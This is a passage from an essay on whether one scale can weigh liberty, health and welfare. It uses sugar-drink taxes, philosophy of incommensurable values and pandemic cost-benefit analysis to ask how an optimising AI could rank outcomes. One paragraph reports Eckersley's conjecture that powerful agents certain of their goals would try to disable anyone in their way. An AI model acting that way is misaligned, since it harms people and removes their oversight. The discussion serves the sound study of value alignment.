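The calculation also assumes that people respond to the tax, and there is now good evidence that they do. Philadelphia has taxed both sugary and diet drinks at 1.5 cents per ounce since January 2017. In a 2019 paper, Christina Roberto and colleagues compared sales at chain stores there with sales in Baltimore, which had no such tax. Sales of taxed drinks in Philadelphia fell by 51 per cent in the first year, but sales rose just outside the city, leaving a net fall of 38 per cent. Stephan Seiler, Anna Tuchman and Song Yao studied the same tax and found that shopping outside the city offset more than half of the fall, leaving a net reduction of 22 per cent. Both studies found a net reduction, but their estimates differ widely for one tax in one city. In Berkeley, California, shopping just over the boundary also seems to have offset about half of the apparent reduction.

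A national tax is much harder to avoid. In January 2014, Mexico introduced a tax of one peso per litre, about 10 per cent of the price. Arantxa Colchero and colleagues tracked purchases by urban households and compared them with the trend before the tax. Purchases of taxed drinks were on average 6 per cent below the expected level in 2014, and 12 per cent below it by December. The poorest households cut back most, by 17 per cent in December. Because the tax applied nationwide, the researchers had no untaxed region for comparison, and anything else that changed in 2014 could account for part of the fall.

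The United Kingdom designed its levy to change the drinks themselves. When the levy began in April 2018, manufacturers paid 18 pence per litre on drinks with at least 5 grams of sugar per 100 millilitres and 24 pence on those with at least 8 grams. They had two years' notice, and many removed enough sugar to escape the levy. Peter Scarborough and colleagues found that 15 per cent of the drinks on sale in early 2019 were above the 5-gram line, whereas earlier trends implied 49 per cent would be. A year after the levy began, households were buying about as much soft drink as the earlier trend predicted, but with 10 per cent less sugar in it.

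A tax on volume, like Philadelphia's, gives manufacturers no reason to cut sugar, because a drink with half the sugar is taxed the same. Allcott and colleagues therefore recommend taxing sugar by the gram, which they estimate would increase the health benefits by 43 per cent. But reformulation can also restrict people's freedom, because a new recipe may replace the old drink, which a tax alone would leave on sale at a higher price. When the makers of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink, cut its sugar by about half in 2018, some fans hoarded the original.

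The effects on health are less certain than the effects on sales. In randomised trials, children and adolescents who switched from sugary to diet drinks for 12 to 18 months were 2 to 4 pounds lighter at the end than those who did not, so the link with weight is fairly secure, at least for the young. The evidence on diabetes and heart disease comes mainly from studies that follow people over time. One extra serving a day is associated with a 13 per cent higher risk of type 2 diabetes and a 17 per cent higher risk of coronary heart disease, but people who drink a lot of cola may also differ from others in diet and exercise. Forecasts that an American tax of 1 cent per ounce would save $17 billion or $24 billion in medical costs over ten years rely largely on such correlations.

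In England, Nina Rogers and colleagues compared the weight of primary school children with earlier trends. About a year and a half after the levy began, obesity among girls aged 10 and 11 was 8 per cent lower than expected. They found no such change among boys of that age or among children aged 4 and 5. The levy may have affected only older girls, but nobody has a good explanation of why it would, so the result is weaker evidence than a fall in every group would have been. Another study found that hospital admissions of children to have decayed teeth removed were 12 per cent lower than expected from earlier trends. This result is easier to believe because sugar damages teeth directly and within a few years.

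### Who may decide

Someone could accept all this evidence, even the internality, and still object that Emil's health is his own business. This is an objection to paternalism, or interfering with people's choices for their own good. Its classic statement is John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859), which holds that society may use force against a person only to prevent harm to others: "His own good, either physical or moral, is not a sufficient warrant."

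Mill allowed an exception for ignorance. If someone is about to cross a bridge that is certain to collapse and there is no time to warn him, a passer-by may pull him back, because the person crossing does not want to fall into the river. If the bridge is merely risky, the passer-by should warn him and let him choose. Sugary drinks are like the risky bridge, so on this view the remedy for poor knowledge of nutrition is a label. Allcott and colleagues agree that information is the direct remedy for ignorance, but see a role for taxes while some people remain uninformed. Labels also do little for people who have read them but can't stop drinking sugary drinks.

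Mill wrote that a tax meant only to make alcohol harder to get differs from prohibition only in degree, and is justified only if prohibition would be. But the state has to tax something, and he thought it should begin with things people can most easily do without, especially those that are harmful in more than small quantities. He therefore approved of taxing alcohol up to the rate that raises the most revenue. By this reasoning, the same tax on cola could be right or wrong depending on its purpose. An optimising machine ranks actions only by their results, so it cannot make this distinction.

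The philosopher Sarah Conly rejects Mill's principle in *Against Autonomy* (2013). Conly argues that psychologists have shown people to be poor at choosing the means to their own ends. People want long and healthy lives but predictably act against that wish, and Conly thinks that leaving them to fail shows them little respect. On this view, the state may forbid some choices outright when a ban would be effective and its burdens reasonable. Conly defended New York City's attempt to ban large servings of sugary drinks in restaurants, which the courts struck down. This is still a limited form of paternalism, because it aims to give people what they want rather than what somebody else thinks they ought to want. The argument therefore hardly applies to a person who honestly prefers cola to a few extra months of life.

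Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar, takes a position between the two. With the economist Richard Thaler, he popularised the "nudge", a change in how options are presented that steers people without forbidding anything or greatly changing prices, such as putting water at eye level and cola on the bottom shelf. A tax of 18 cents a can changes the price too much to count as a nudge. Sunstein doesn't rule out stronger measures, and wrote with Allcott in 2015 about how to regulate internalities. But he thinks a full count of costs and benefits will usually favour measures that leave people free to choose. One reason is that people differ. A drinker with perfect knowledge and self-control has no internality to correct, yet pays the same tax as someone with a large one.

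Mario Rizzo and Glen Whitman, economists with libertarian sympathies, make the most thorough case against such policies in *Escaping Paternalism* (2020). They doubt that planners can know what a person would choose without bias, or even that there is always a fact to know. A woman who wants to be slim and also wants a cola has two wishes, and Rizzo and Whitman see no reason to call the first her real one. People also manage their own weaknesses, for example by never keeping cola at home. A tax set to offset the original weakness would then correct for it a second time.

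Libertarians often reject the externality argument too. Emil's diabetes costs his neighbours money only because the state or an insurer makes them share his bills. If that justifies taxing his cola, it would also justify taxing skiing or physical inactivity. Supporters of the tax can answer that it is fair to ask people who accept shared insurance to limit what they cost one another. Whether that answer works depends on how much real choice people had about joining.

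### Values and profits in Germany

Some people oppose a drinks tax because they would lose money by it, not because of a view about welfare or liberty. Others would gain money from it. Germany's new tax shows how hard it can be to tell these motives apart.

In 2026 the German chancellor's office stopped the finance minister's plan for a tax, but the governing parties then agreed on a compromise with two rates, which the cabinet approved on 14 October (ntv, *Kabinett beschließt Zuckersteuer auf Getränke*, 2026). The rates were 26 cents per litre on drinks with at least 5 grams of sugar per 100 millilitres and 32 cents on those with at least 8 grams (about 0.8 and 0.9 euro cents per ounce), according to 王's report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, *德国拟2027年开征含糖饮料税* (2026). Some Christian Democrats had objected that the tax would raise food prices.

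The Bundestag, the lower house of parliament, passed the tax on 27 November. It is now due to start on 1 January 2028, six months later than planned and in three phases, according to FoodBev Media's *Germany approves sugar tax on drinks from 2028*. Apotheke Adhoc's *Zuckersteuer ab 2028, Stromsteuer sinkt für ein Jahr* reports three "Stufen", which can mean either stages or rate bands. The tax passed with the federal budget, which members approved by 316 votes to 260, according to Deutsches Ärzteblatt's *Bundestag* (2026). The vote is a weak measure of support for the tax, because members were also voting on €556 billion of spending.

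One way to separate interests from values is to ask whether the tax's stated purpose can explain each of its features. The government says the tax is meant to get manufacturers to use less sugar and so reduce obesity, diabetes, heart disease and tooth decay, especially among the young. This explains the sugar thresholds. It could also explain the delay, since new recipes take time, although a delay saves manufacturers money whether or not they change their recipes. It can't explain why the October draft exempted producers that make less than a million litres a year, because a sugary drink is just as bad for the teeth when a small firm makes it. That exemption was meant to spare small businesses, which a voter may think is a good reason, but it has nothing to do with drinkers' welfare.

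The exemption for pure fruit juice is harder to classify. Allcott and colleagues think it makes sense only if the vitamins make up for the sugar. Juice producers benefit from the exemption, but many people with no financial interest in juice sincerely believe it is healthy.

The state also has a financial interest in the tax. The draft tax was expected to raise about €690 million in 2027 and €925 million in 2028, and FoodBev Media reports that the revenue will let the government reduce a planned subsidy to the public health insurance fund. If the tax stopped everyone from buying sugary drinks, this revenue would disappear. The need for revenue makes the tax easier to defend by Mill's reasoning, but a suspicious opponent will take it as proof that the health argument is a pretext.

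Profits still belong in a measure of collective welfare, because they go to people. Allcott and colleagues count losses to shareholders and employees, weighted by how much those people need the money. But it would be a mistake to count the same loss twice, as money and again as a moral objection. A machine that learned what people value from speeches, petitions and submissions to parliament could easily make this mistake, since a bottler may call the tax an attack on freedom, just as a libertarian may. The bottler's financial interest makes its sincerity doubtful but doesn't make the argument wrong, so the argument has to be judged on its merits.

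### Putting a price on the lost freedom

If losing freedom makes people worse off, a machine maximising welfare would need to put a number on that loss, as the research group CEARCH has tried to do. CEARCH looks for unusually cost-effective ways to give to charity. In a report written mainly by its managing director, Joel Tan, it recommends funding campaigns for drinks taxes and estimates that these campaigns do about 50 times as much good per dollar as the leading charities recommended by the evaluator GiveWell. To address the objection that such taxes reduce freedom, CEARCH surveyed 16 people, mostly readers of an online forum for effective altruists, who try to do as much good as possible with their money and time.

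From its survey, CEARCH estimated the loss from a complete ban on sugary drinks at about 0.001 healthy life years per person per year, or roughly nine hours. It used two methods. Respondents first judged how bad life imprisonment is as a fraction of death, how bad never eating tasty food is as a fraction of life imprisonment, and how bad losing sugary drinks is as a fraction of never eating tasty food. Multiplying these fractions gave about 0.016 years. Respondents then named the share of their income they would pay for a year's exemption from the ban, which CEARCH converted into about 0.0012 years. That is equivalent to about $17 for someone who earns $40,000.

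The first result is more than ten times the second. CEARCH gave the second result ten times the weight of the first because the answers behind it varied less. A commenter on the forum pointed out that smaller answers naturally vary less in absolute terms, and that the two sets of answers were about equally spread relative to their averages. The commenter also suspected that the two questions measured different things.

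Even the lower figure looks large next to the health benefits. The world loses about 90 million healthy life years to diabetes annually, on the figures under discussion. If a ban on sugary drinks prevented 5 per cent of that, it would save 4.5 million, or about 0.0006 per person, which is less than the 0.001 lost. Tan replied, fairly, that this comparison leaves out heart disease and economic effects. CEARCH was also proposing a tax, not a ban. But a tax prevents less disease than a ban and takes away less freedom, so the ratio of health benefit to lost freedom would not necessarily improve.

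The tax came out much better in CEARCH's calculation because of an assumption about the value of choice. Tan assumed that freedom rises with the tenth root of the quantity of drinks a person can afford. A 20 per cent tax reduces that quantity to 83 per cent, and the tenth root of 0.83 is about 0.98, so only 2 per cent of the freedom is lost. On the same assumption, someone who could afford only a tenth as many drinks would keep about 80 per cent of their freedom to buy them, which is hard to believe. Tan also divided the estimated loss by ten to allow for diet drinks, although the survey had already told respondents that they could still buy those.

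Tan accepted some of the criticisms, including one about a mistake in the original arithmetic, and revised the calculation. The revision also averaged the answers with a geometric mean, which gives less influence to very high answers, and this reduced the loss from 0.001 to 0.0002. Another commenter gave the example of three people who would lose 0.1, 0.001 and 0.001 years. Together they lose 0.102 years, but a geometric mean implies a total of only 0.014. Shrinking the high answer makes sense if it is an error, but if that person really does care a hundred times as much as the others, it leaves out most of her loss.

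CEARCH's summary now puts the loss of freedom at 0.4 per cent of the health benefit. The first commenter used an ordinary average and a less extreme assumption about the value of choice, and got a loss several times larger than the benefit. Weighting the two methods equally raised it to 1,100 per cent of the benefit. All these figures come from the same 16 people. A larger and more representative sample would help with one problem, which is that nobody knows whether forum readers care more or less about such freedoms than other people. Tan guessed that they care more, because they are highly educated, while the commenter guessed that they care less, because most American effective altruists are Democrats and a poll had found more opposition to these taxes among Republicans.

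Even with a bigger sample, it would be unclear what the answers mean. One respondent might offer $17 for an exemption because he loves cola, while another who never drinks it might offer the same amount because she hates being told what to drink. Some respondents valued the drinks at zero but may still have thought that the government had no right to ban them.

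## Whether liberty, health and happiness can be put on one scale

The survey about banning sugary drinks produced a figure for lost freedom, but people can give a figure when asked even if liberty, health and happiness have no common scale. An optimising machine needs such a scale. Some philosophers deny that one exists, and if they are right, better surveys will not find it.

### Berlin on values that conflict

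The best-known case against a single scale comes from a 1958 lecture by Isaiah Berlin, a political philosopher and historian of ideas. In *Two Concepts of Liberty*, Berlin (1969) observes that where people agree on ends, the only questions left are technical ones about means. An optimising machine would be very useful in such a society. But Berlin thought that human ends are many and that some of them clash. *Positive versus Negative Liberty*, an extract from the lecture, calls it "demonstrably false" that "some single formula" could harmonise them all. People therefore have to choose between ends, and Berlin thought this necessity made the freedom to choose valuable in itself.

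The philosopher Ruth Chang (2013) explains in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)* that Berlin called two values incommensurable when nobody can fully achieve both. For example, a woman who learns that her husband has been unfaithful gains knowledge but may lose her happiness. A judge who shows mercy may have to give up some justice.

Real conflicts of this kind don't rule out optimisation. A shopper with ten euros can't buy all the bread and wine she wants, but because both have prices, she can work out the best basket. A machine could treat health and liberty in the same way if there were a rate of exchange between them. Berlin seems to have believed that sometimes there is none, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on him finds many ambiguities in his account of plural values. Later philosophers made the argument more precise.

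### Raz and the small improvement

Joseph Raz, a legal and political philosopher, described a person who could succeed either as a lawyer or as a clarinettist. Neither career seems better for that person, but Raz thought the two were not equally good either. He called such options incommensurable. Other philosophers use that word only for goods without a common scale, so it is clearer to call the options unranked.

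The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* sets out the reasoning, which Chang named the small-improvement argument. Applied to Farah, it runs as follows.

1. The legal career is neither better nor worse for her than the musical one.
2. The legal career with a slightly higher salary is better than the same career without it.
3. The better-paid legal career is still not better than the musical one.
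4. If the two original careers were equally good, anything better than one would be better than the other, and the rise in salary would settle the matter. By step 3 it does not, so they are not equally good.
5. The legal career is therefore neither better than the musical one, nor worse, nor equally good.

Anyone who accepts this has to give up scoring careers with single numbers. Two numbers are either equal or one is larger, but Farah's careers are not equally good and neither is better than the other.

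Steps 1 and 3 are judgements, and Farah may be ignorant. Perhaps one career is better and she can't tell which. Chang (2017), in *Hard Choices*, answers with a case in which ignorance is unlikely. You taste a lemon sorbet and a slice of apple pie, and neither tastes better to you. Adding whipped cream improves the pie, but it still doesn't taste better to you than the sorbet. Since the only question is how the desserts taste to you now, there is little left for you to find out. This doesn't prove that careers work the same way, but it makes ignorance a less obvious explanation.

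Another of Raz's arguments concerns goods that people refuse to price. Someone offered a large sum to leave her husband for a month will probably be indignant. Raz thought that refusing to exchange companionship for money is part of what it takes to be a companion at all, so her refusal need not mean that she ranks companionship above money. Someone who accepts the money shows that she isn't capable of that relationship, not that she has miscalculated. Some people may refuse to put a price on their freedom for a similar reason. Chang replies that this attitude is lopsided. People who would never sell a friendship would pay to save one, which suggests that they rank friendship above money, at least up to some very large sum.

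### Options on a par

Chang accepts the small-improvement argument but thinks Farah's careers can still be compared. Goods can be easy to compare even without a common unit. A lifetime's achievement contributes more to a person's welfare than a slice of apple pie, though nobody can say how many slices it is worth. The three usual verdicts, better, worse and equally good, come from measuring lengths and weights, and Chang sees no reason why values should work the same way. Chang adds a fourth verdict, that two options can be "on a par".

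*Hard Choices* explains this by separating the size of the difference between two options from its direction. If sorbet tastes better than mud, the difference is large and favours the sorbet. If two servings of sorbet are identical, the difference is zero and favours neither. Sorbet and apple pie differ a good deal as pleasures, but the difference favours neither.

Chang argues that such options are comparable by imagining a line of sculptors, each slightly less creative than the one before, running from Michelangelo down to someone plainly less creative than Mozart and therefore comparable with him. A tiny change in talent surely can't turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one, so Mozart must be comparable with every sculptor in the line, including Michelangelo. Several philosophers have objected to this argument. One reason for caution is that the same reasoning leads to the false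 conclusion that a heap of sand remains a heap however many grains one takes away.

Chang thinks people should treat options on a par differently from equally good ones. Tossing a coin is a reasonable way to choose between equally good options, but when options are on a par, a person can commit herself to one, which gives her a reason she did not have before. If Farah commits herself to the clarinet, she has a reason to turn down the law firm next year. No survey of her desires could have revealed that reason in advance, because her commitment created it. Cherwell's interview *Ruth Chang* (2026) describes forcing a ranking on such options as "a kind of value distortion" and suggests that people who left the choice to AI would resemble children who turn into whatever their parents want. This view is persuasive for careers but harder to apply to public policy, where somebody has to make the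 commitment on behalf of people who would have made a different one.

### Three replies

Monists, who hold that there is only one basic value, can explain much of the apparent conflict between values. Each further doughnut gives less pleasure than the last (diminishing marginal value), so a man who won't swap an evening with friends for any number of doughnuts may refuse just because he expects the later ones to give him little pleasure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on value pluralism also includes Thomas Hurka's reply to the objection that monists can't explain regret. Someone who gives ten units of pleasure to Ben instead of five to Ana has done the most good, but may still regret that Ana got nothing.

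Monists have trouble finding a single value that is broad enough. Pleasure is fairly specific, but it leaves out much of what people seem to care about. "Welfare" covers everything, but may just be a name for a collection of goods. We also can't infer from the number of values whether every good can be ranked against every other. A person might be unable to rank the rush of hearing good news against the slow pleasure of an afternoon on the beach, though both are pleasures. Conversely, the philosopher James Griffin thought that people could rank quite different goods by their worth to a life without supposing that the goods shared a single value.

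John Broome's alternative explanation is that words like "better" are vague. For some men, it is neither true nor false that they are bald, even if we count their hairs. If "better" works like that, it may be neither true nor false that law is the better career for Farah, and a small rise in salary may not change that. This explanation has the advantage of relying only on vagueness, which everybody already accepts. Broome also argued that vagueness leaves no room for truly unranked options, but his argument depends on a principle about comparisons to which other philosophers have found many counterexamples. Chang objects that if it were merely indeterminate which career is better, Farah could reasonably choose however she liked, which would make the choice easy. The dispute makes little difference to a machine, because whether its ranking is incomplete or only vague, the ranking won't settle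 which of these options to choose.

The most practical reply is that people can compare these goods, even those they call priceless, because they trade them against one another all the time. Chang's example is an emergency doctor who could save lives for 20 hours a day but works 16 and spends some of the remaining time on good meals. Few would say that she has valued life incorrectly. Researchers have also estimated how the public trades lives against freedom in a pandemic.

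A record of choices cannot show that every pair of options has a ranking, because people also choose between options they cannot rank. In *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, Wang (2025) considers someone who goes on holiday to Lisbon instead of Barcelona. He may have already preferred Lisbon, picked it arbitrarily because he could not rank the cities, or thought about it until he formed a preference. The booking looks the same in each case, and an AI system that learns from bookings will record a preference for Lisbon. To detect that he could not rank the cities, researchers would have to make the Barcelona option slightly better and see whether he switched.

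A rough common unit may still be good enough. Aristotle denied that money measures all value but suggested that it could serve for practical purposes. A rough unit seems adequate for a town council deciding whether to repair a bridge, but less so for a machine that searches a vast number of options for the highest score, because the search may favour options where the unit is most misleading.

### What a machine can do with an incomplete ranking

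An incomplete ranking can still rule out many options. Wang describes a study in which Bertsimas and colleagues simulated hundreds of rules for sharing donated livers across the United States. For each rule, they recorded deaths, regional differences in access and how far the livers travelled. They could discard every rule outside the Pareto frontier and left the choice among the rest to policymakers.

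A machine could instead choose any option as long as no other option is better. The economist Amartya Sen distinguished this from optimising in the strict sense, which requires an option at least as good as every other. Farah has no such option, but no option is better than either of her careers, so this rule lets her choose either one.

The rule causes trouble when it is applied repeatedly. Suppose Farah has chosen music and is then offered a legal career slightly worse than the original one. It is unranked against music, so she may switch. If she is then offered a musical career slightly worse than her first, she may switch again. After enough permitted switches, she is much worse off than when she started. Broome's remedy is that in choosing law over music she has also rejected every worse musical career, and should not accept one later unless she disowns her earlier choice. A machine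 could follow this advice by keeping a list of the options it has given up and refusing anything worse than one of them.

The philosopher Caspar Hare pointed out a further problem involving chance. Suppose one ticket gives Farah the legal career if a coin lands heads and the musical career if it lands tails, with a small cash bonus either way. Another ticket gives her music for heads and law for tails, with no bonus. The first ticket looks obviously better, since it offers the same chances and more money. Yet however the coin lands, the career and bonus it gives her are not better than the career the other ticket would have given her. Hare would take the bonus, but a machine that compared the tickets only result by result would have no basis for choosing it.

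Designers can avoid gaps by choosing weights. A self-driving car typically adds up weighted scores for safety, comfort, progress and energy use, and engineers adjust the weights until it drives well. Wang notes that nobody claims these weights express a defensible ethical judgement.

Weights can also rule out a compromise before anyone has considered it. Suppose a care home is deciding how freely residents may go out, and scores each policy from 0 to 10 on health and on liberty.

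| | Health | Liberty | Score with equal weights | Score with 70 per cent on health | Equal weights, after taking square roots |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locked doors | 10 | 0 | **5** | **7** | 1.6 |
| Escorted outings | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | **2** |
| Open doors | 0 | 10 | **5** | 3 | 1.6 |

Neither of the other policies beats escorted outings on both values. Locked doors are worse for liberty, and open doors are worse for health. But no fixed weighting of these scores ever selects the outings. If health gets a share *w* of the weight and liberty gets 1 − *w*, the policies score as follows:

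locked doors: 10*w*

escorted outings: 4*w* + 4(1 − *w*) = 4

open doors: 10(1 − *w*)

The scores for locked and open doors always add up to 10, so at least one of them is 5 or more. The outings always score 4, so adjusting the weights only changes whether locked or open doors score highest.

A defender of fixed weights could say that the outings should lose, because tossing a coin between locked and open doors would give an average of 5 for health and 5 for liberty, which is better than 4 and 4. This is a fair point if only averages matter, but the coin toss would leave the residents either locked in or unprotected.

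The outings can win if each further unit of a good counts for less than the one before. This is plausible here, since a first walk outside probably matters more to a resident than the freedom to stay out all night. One way to express this is to take the square root of each score. With equal weights, the outings then score 2 and the other policies about 1.6, and the outings stay ahead as long as health gets between 37 and 63 per cent of the weight. A much weaker effect would not be enough. If the home raised each score to the power of 0.9 rather than 0.5 (the square root), each further unit would count for only slightly less than the one before, and the outings would lose again by about 3.5 to 4.

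The example shows that choosing a formula is as much a judgement about values as choosing the weights. Both calculations use the same scores of 10, 4 and 0, and the care home cannot work out from those scores how quickly liberty loses its importance. The example does not show that health and liberty are incommensurable, because the square-root formula still puts them on one scale.

Finally, the machine could hand the choice back to people. Chang leads a research team building tools for this purpose, according to the Oxford Faculty of Law's *The Parity Model*. The machine first has to recognise which choices are hard, and listing the options that no alternative beats in every respect is a poor way to find them. In Wang's example, preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake would both stay on the list, because the cake is better in one respect, as cake.

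Wang proposes giving the machine several sets of weights, each of which a reasonable person could hold. If the same option scores highest under every set, the machine acts. Otherwise, it reports that the choice is hard. The idea builds on a theory by Alan Hájek and Wlodek Rabinowicz, in which two options are unranked when it is permissible to prefer either. In the care home, suppose one set of weights gives health 45 per cent and another gives it 55 per cent. Open doors win by 5.5 to 4.5 under the first set, and locked doors win by the same margin under the second. Raising the liberty score of open doors from 10 to 10.5 does not change which option wins under either set, as the small-improvement argument requires. Raising it to 13 makes open doors win under both.

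This is a neat way to represent a gap, though Wang has not built it. It also has the same fault as fixed weights. Both sets of weights put escorted outings, the compromise, last, so the machine would ask people to choose between locked and open doors without recommending it. To avoid this, the designers would have to vary the formula's shape as well as its weights, and they would still have to decide which formulas a reasonable person could hold.

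Handing choices back to passengers is also too slow for a self-driving car, which can't consult them about every gap in the traffic. Language models might help by predicting which choices people would find hard. Wang thinks this is possible in theory but doubts it would work in practice, because the available data rarely distinguish an unranked pair of options from a tie or from uncertainty.

### Whether plural values rule out a fixed goal

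In Wang's view, a machine may need to be able to recognise hard choices. Eckersley (2019) goes further in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, arguing that no AI system making high-stakes decisions should have a complete ranking of outcomes as its goal.

The argument starts from theorems in population ethics, which compares groups of people that differ in size and welfare. Each theorem combines several principles that most people find hard to reject. One such principle is that a population is better than another of the same size if its members are all equally well off and better off than anyone in the other. Together, the principles rank a first population above a second, the second above a third, and so on until the last ranks above the first, so no complete ranking can satisfy them all.

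Eckersley proposes building uncertainty into the machine's rankings. One version uses a partial ordering, which leaves some pairs of populations unranked. At least two comparisons in the loop must stay open, because if only one did, the others would settle it. For example, if the first population ranks above the second and the second above the third, then the first must rank above the third.

Another version gives every comparison a probability, such as 70 per cent that one outcome is better. In a loop of *n* comparisons, every complete ranking must violate at least one, so the probabilities of violation add up to at least 1, and the largest is at least 1/*n*. With four comparisons, the machine must therefore accept at least a 25 per cent chance of violating some principle. It could act when one option is far more likely than the rest to be best, and otherwise ask for supervision. It could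 also do nothing, choose at random or look for a better option, but Eckersley considers none of these ideal.

The proofs are sound, but they apply only to principles that form a loop. The three care home policies form no loop, and the square-root formula ranks them without contradiction. Eckersley conjectures, but does not prove, that similar trouble arises between welfare, freedom, knowledge and fairness. A designer can also escape a theorem by rejecting one of its principles, as some philosophers do. Eckersley thinks building such a rejection into a powerful machine would be irresponsible while people disagree so much about which principle should go. This judgement about risk is a good reason for caution, although the theorems do not prove it.

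Eckersley also conjectures that powerful agents that are certain of their open-ended goals will almost always try to disable others who might get in their way, while uncertain agents will mostly leave others alone. Doubt often makes people more tolerant, but a machine could average over its doubts, arrive at one ranking and pursue it as single-mindedly as if it had been certain. Whether it leaves others alone depends largely on its uncertainty leading it to stop and ask.

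*The Specification Trap* makes the broadest claim, that no fixed specification of values is enough to keep a highly capable, autonomous AI system aligned with human values. Its argument from pluralism is that a utility function ranks all outcomes by giving each a number, but if Berlin is right, no such ranking captures human values. Any utility function would therefore weight those values arbitrarily, contradict itself or leave some of them out. Written principles such as "be helpful and harmless" don't help, because they name conflicting values without specifying which should take priority.

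This argument depends on the strong reading of Berlin, in which some conflicts between values have no correct exchange rate. The weaker claim, that people can't have everything they value, is compatible with a utility function. Even on the strong reading, pluralism rules out only a complete ranking. Wang's several sets of weights would also be a fixed specification, and they leave options unranked where the values don't rank them. The machine still has to do something when it reaches such options, as the paper would answer, but the specification could require it to ask.

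The paper's case against fixed specifications in general depends on two further arguments. The first is that facts about what people choose cannot establish what they ought to value. The second is that a powerful system changes the world until its original concepts no longer fit. For example, if an assistant has spent years winning a user's trust, the user's "consent" may no longer mean what it meant when the designers wrote the rule. The paper favours systems whose values keep developing through contact with people, but concedes that these systems would also have to choose between conflicting values whenever they acted, case by case, as people do.

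## Restricting movement in a pandemic: one policy for people who weigh things differently

A stay-at-home order leaves people much less room to act on their own preferences than a cola tax does. Someone who likes cola can pay 18 cents more per can and keep drinking it, and someone who never drinks it can ignore the tax. In a pandemic, Hana, who is thirty and owns a bar, would accept a small risk of infection to keep it open. Gustav, who is seventy-eight and has weak lungs, would give up a great deal of company to stay alive. If the bar stays open, the virus can spread from Hana's customers to people who avoid bars, including the man who delivers Gustav's groceries. If the government closes it, Hana loses her income. A government can treat regions or groups differently, but people in the same town still catch the virus from one another.

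Paternalism, the main objection to the drinks tax, has little force here because infection harms other people, and Mill allowed society to use force to prevent that. But his principle doesn't specify how much risk to others justifies how much restriction. Most of Hana's customers are not infected on any given evening, and the chance that one of them indirectly causes a death is tiny. Governments leave bars open every winter even though influenza kills people. Nearly everyone therefore accepts some risk to others so that ordinary life can go on, but people disagree about how much.

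### What preventing a death is worth

Economists usually approach such choices with cost-benefit analysis. They express every gain and loss in money and favour a policy if the gains exceed the losses. Suppose a country of 100 million people is considering a three-month lockdown that would prevent 100,000 deaths and cost $500 billion, or $5,000 per person. To compare the two, economists have to put a monetary value on preventing a death.

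One such price is the value of a statistical life, which is what people would pay for a small reduction in their risk of dying, divided by the size of the reduction. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to cut their own risk by 1 in 10,000, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. *Your Money, Your Life, or Your Freedom?* (Belle and Cantarelli, 2021) explains that researchers infer these amounts from the extra pay that workers accept for dangerous jobs, the discounts on homes in dangerous neighbourhoods and the premiums that drivers pay for safer cars. Researchers also ask people about hypothetical risks. At $10 million per death prevented, the lockdown's benefit is $1 trillion, twice its cost.

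Health economists more often count healthy years, using quality-adjusted life years. Suppose the people the lockdown would save are mostly old and have eight healthy years left on average. If a healthy year is worth $100,000, preventing each death is worth $800,000 and the total benefit is $80 billion, less than a sixth of the cost.

| Value of preventing one death | Total benefit | Benefit minus cost |
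|---|---|---|
| $10 million, whatever the person's age | $1,000 billion | +$500 billion |
| 8 years at $250,000 a year | $200 billion | −$300 billion |
| 8 years at $100,000 a year | $80 billion | −$420 billion |

The middle row shows where the gap comes from. It divides the $10 million by the 40 years a typical worker might have left, which gives $250,000 a year. Counting years instead of deaths cuts the benefit to a fifth, because the people saved have 8 years left rather than 40. Valuing a year at $100,000 instead of $250,000 cuts it again, to two-fifths of that. The lockdown would break even if preventing a death were worth $5 million, or if a healthy year were worth $625,000.

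Valuing every life at $10 million makes Gustav's death and Hana's equally bad, which appeals to people who think all lives have equal worth. But the figure comes largely from working-age people who face small risks, and it may not reflect what a man of seventy-eight would pay. It also depends on income, since poor people can't afford to pay as much for safety. Officials can avoid giving rich people's lives more weight by applying one average to everybody, but that choice is based on a sense of fairness rather than on measurement.

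Counting years gives a healthy year the same value whoever lives it. If Hana has 50 healthy years ahead of her, preventing her death counts for about six times as much as preventing Gustav's. Most people probably agree that it is worse to die at thirty than at seventy-eight, though many would reject a ratio of six to one. The method also disadvantages disabled people, because it usually gives less weight to a year lived with a disability, so saving their lives counts for less.

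Neither calculation includes the loss of liberty itself. A survey described in *Subjective burden of government-imposed Covid-19 restrictions in Switzerland* tried to measure this loss as an amount of time, as health economists do for diseases. It asked people to imagine 12 months of wearing a mask everywhere in public, with no travel, restaurants, clubs or gyms, and offered them a shorter period of normal life instead. Someone who would accept 10 normal months in place of 12 restricted ones treats the restrictions as equivalent to losing a sixth of that year.

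The imaginary lockdown saves 800,000 healthy years, but 100 million people each spend a quarter of a year under it, a total of 25 million years. By this method, if restrictions make that time 3.2 per cent worse on average, the loss cancels the whole gain in health, even without counting the money. A loss of that size is equivalent to each person giving up about three days of life to avoid three months of lockdown.

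A supporter of the lockdown could fairly reply that life without it would not be normal either, since many people would be ill, grieving or afraid to go out. Some people would also deny that any number of small losses can be as bad as 100,000 deaths. The Swiss questions would not help much here, because they moved in steps of two months, from 12 to 10 to 8, while the answer that matters is about 12 days in a year.

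### What people chose when researchers asked them

These prices come from jobs, houses and hospitals. In choice experiments, researchers instead ask people to choose between pandemic policies that differ in their features, and infer from the choices how much weight they give each feature.

*Diabolical dilemmas of COVID-19* (Chorus, Sandorf and Mouter, 2020) reports 1,009 usable surveys collected in the Netherlands on 22 April 2020, the day after the prime minister spoke of diabolical dilemmas at a televised press conference. Each respondent chose nine times between two ways of leaving lockdown. The survey described each policy only by its effects, without mentioning the closure of schools or bars. The seven effects were deaths, lasting physical injuries, lasting mental injuries, children left behind at school, households with a large and lasting loss of income, a one-off tax, and pressure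 on health workers.

The researchers then looked for the weights that best predicted the choices. In their simplest model, 10,000 deaths had a weight of −0.572 and 100,000 lasting mental injuries had a weight of −0.382. One death therefore counted as much as about 15 mental injuries:

(0.572 ÷ 10,000) ÷ (0.382 ÷ 100,000) ≈ 15

By the same method, the average respondent would accept lasting educational harm to 18 children, or a lasting loss of more than 15 per cent of income for 77 households, to prevent one death. They would also accept a tax of about €2,900 per household to prevent 10,000 deaths. With about eight million households in the country, that is €2.3 million per death prevented, close to the €2.6 million that Dutch authorities use in road safety.

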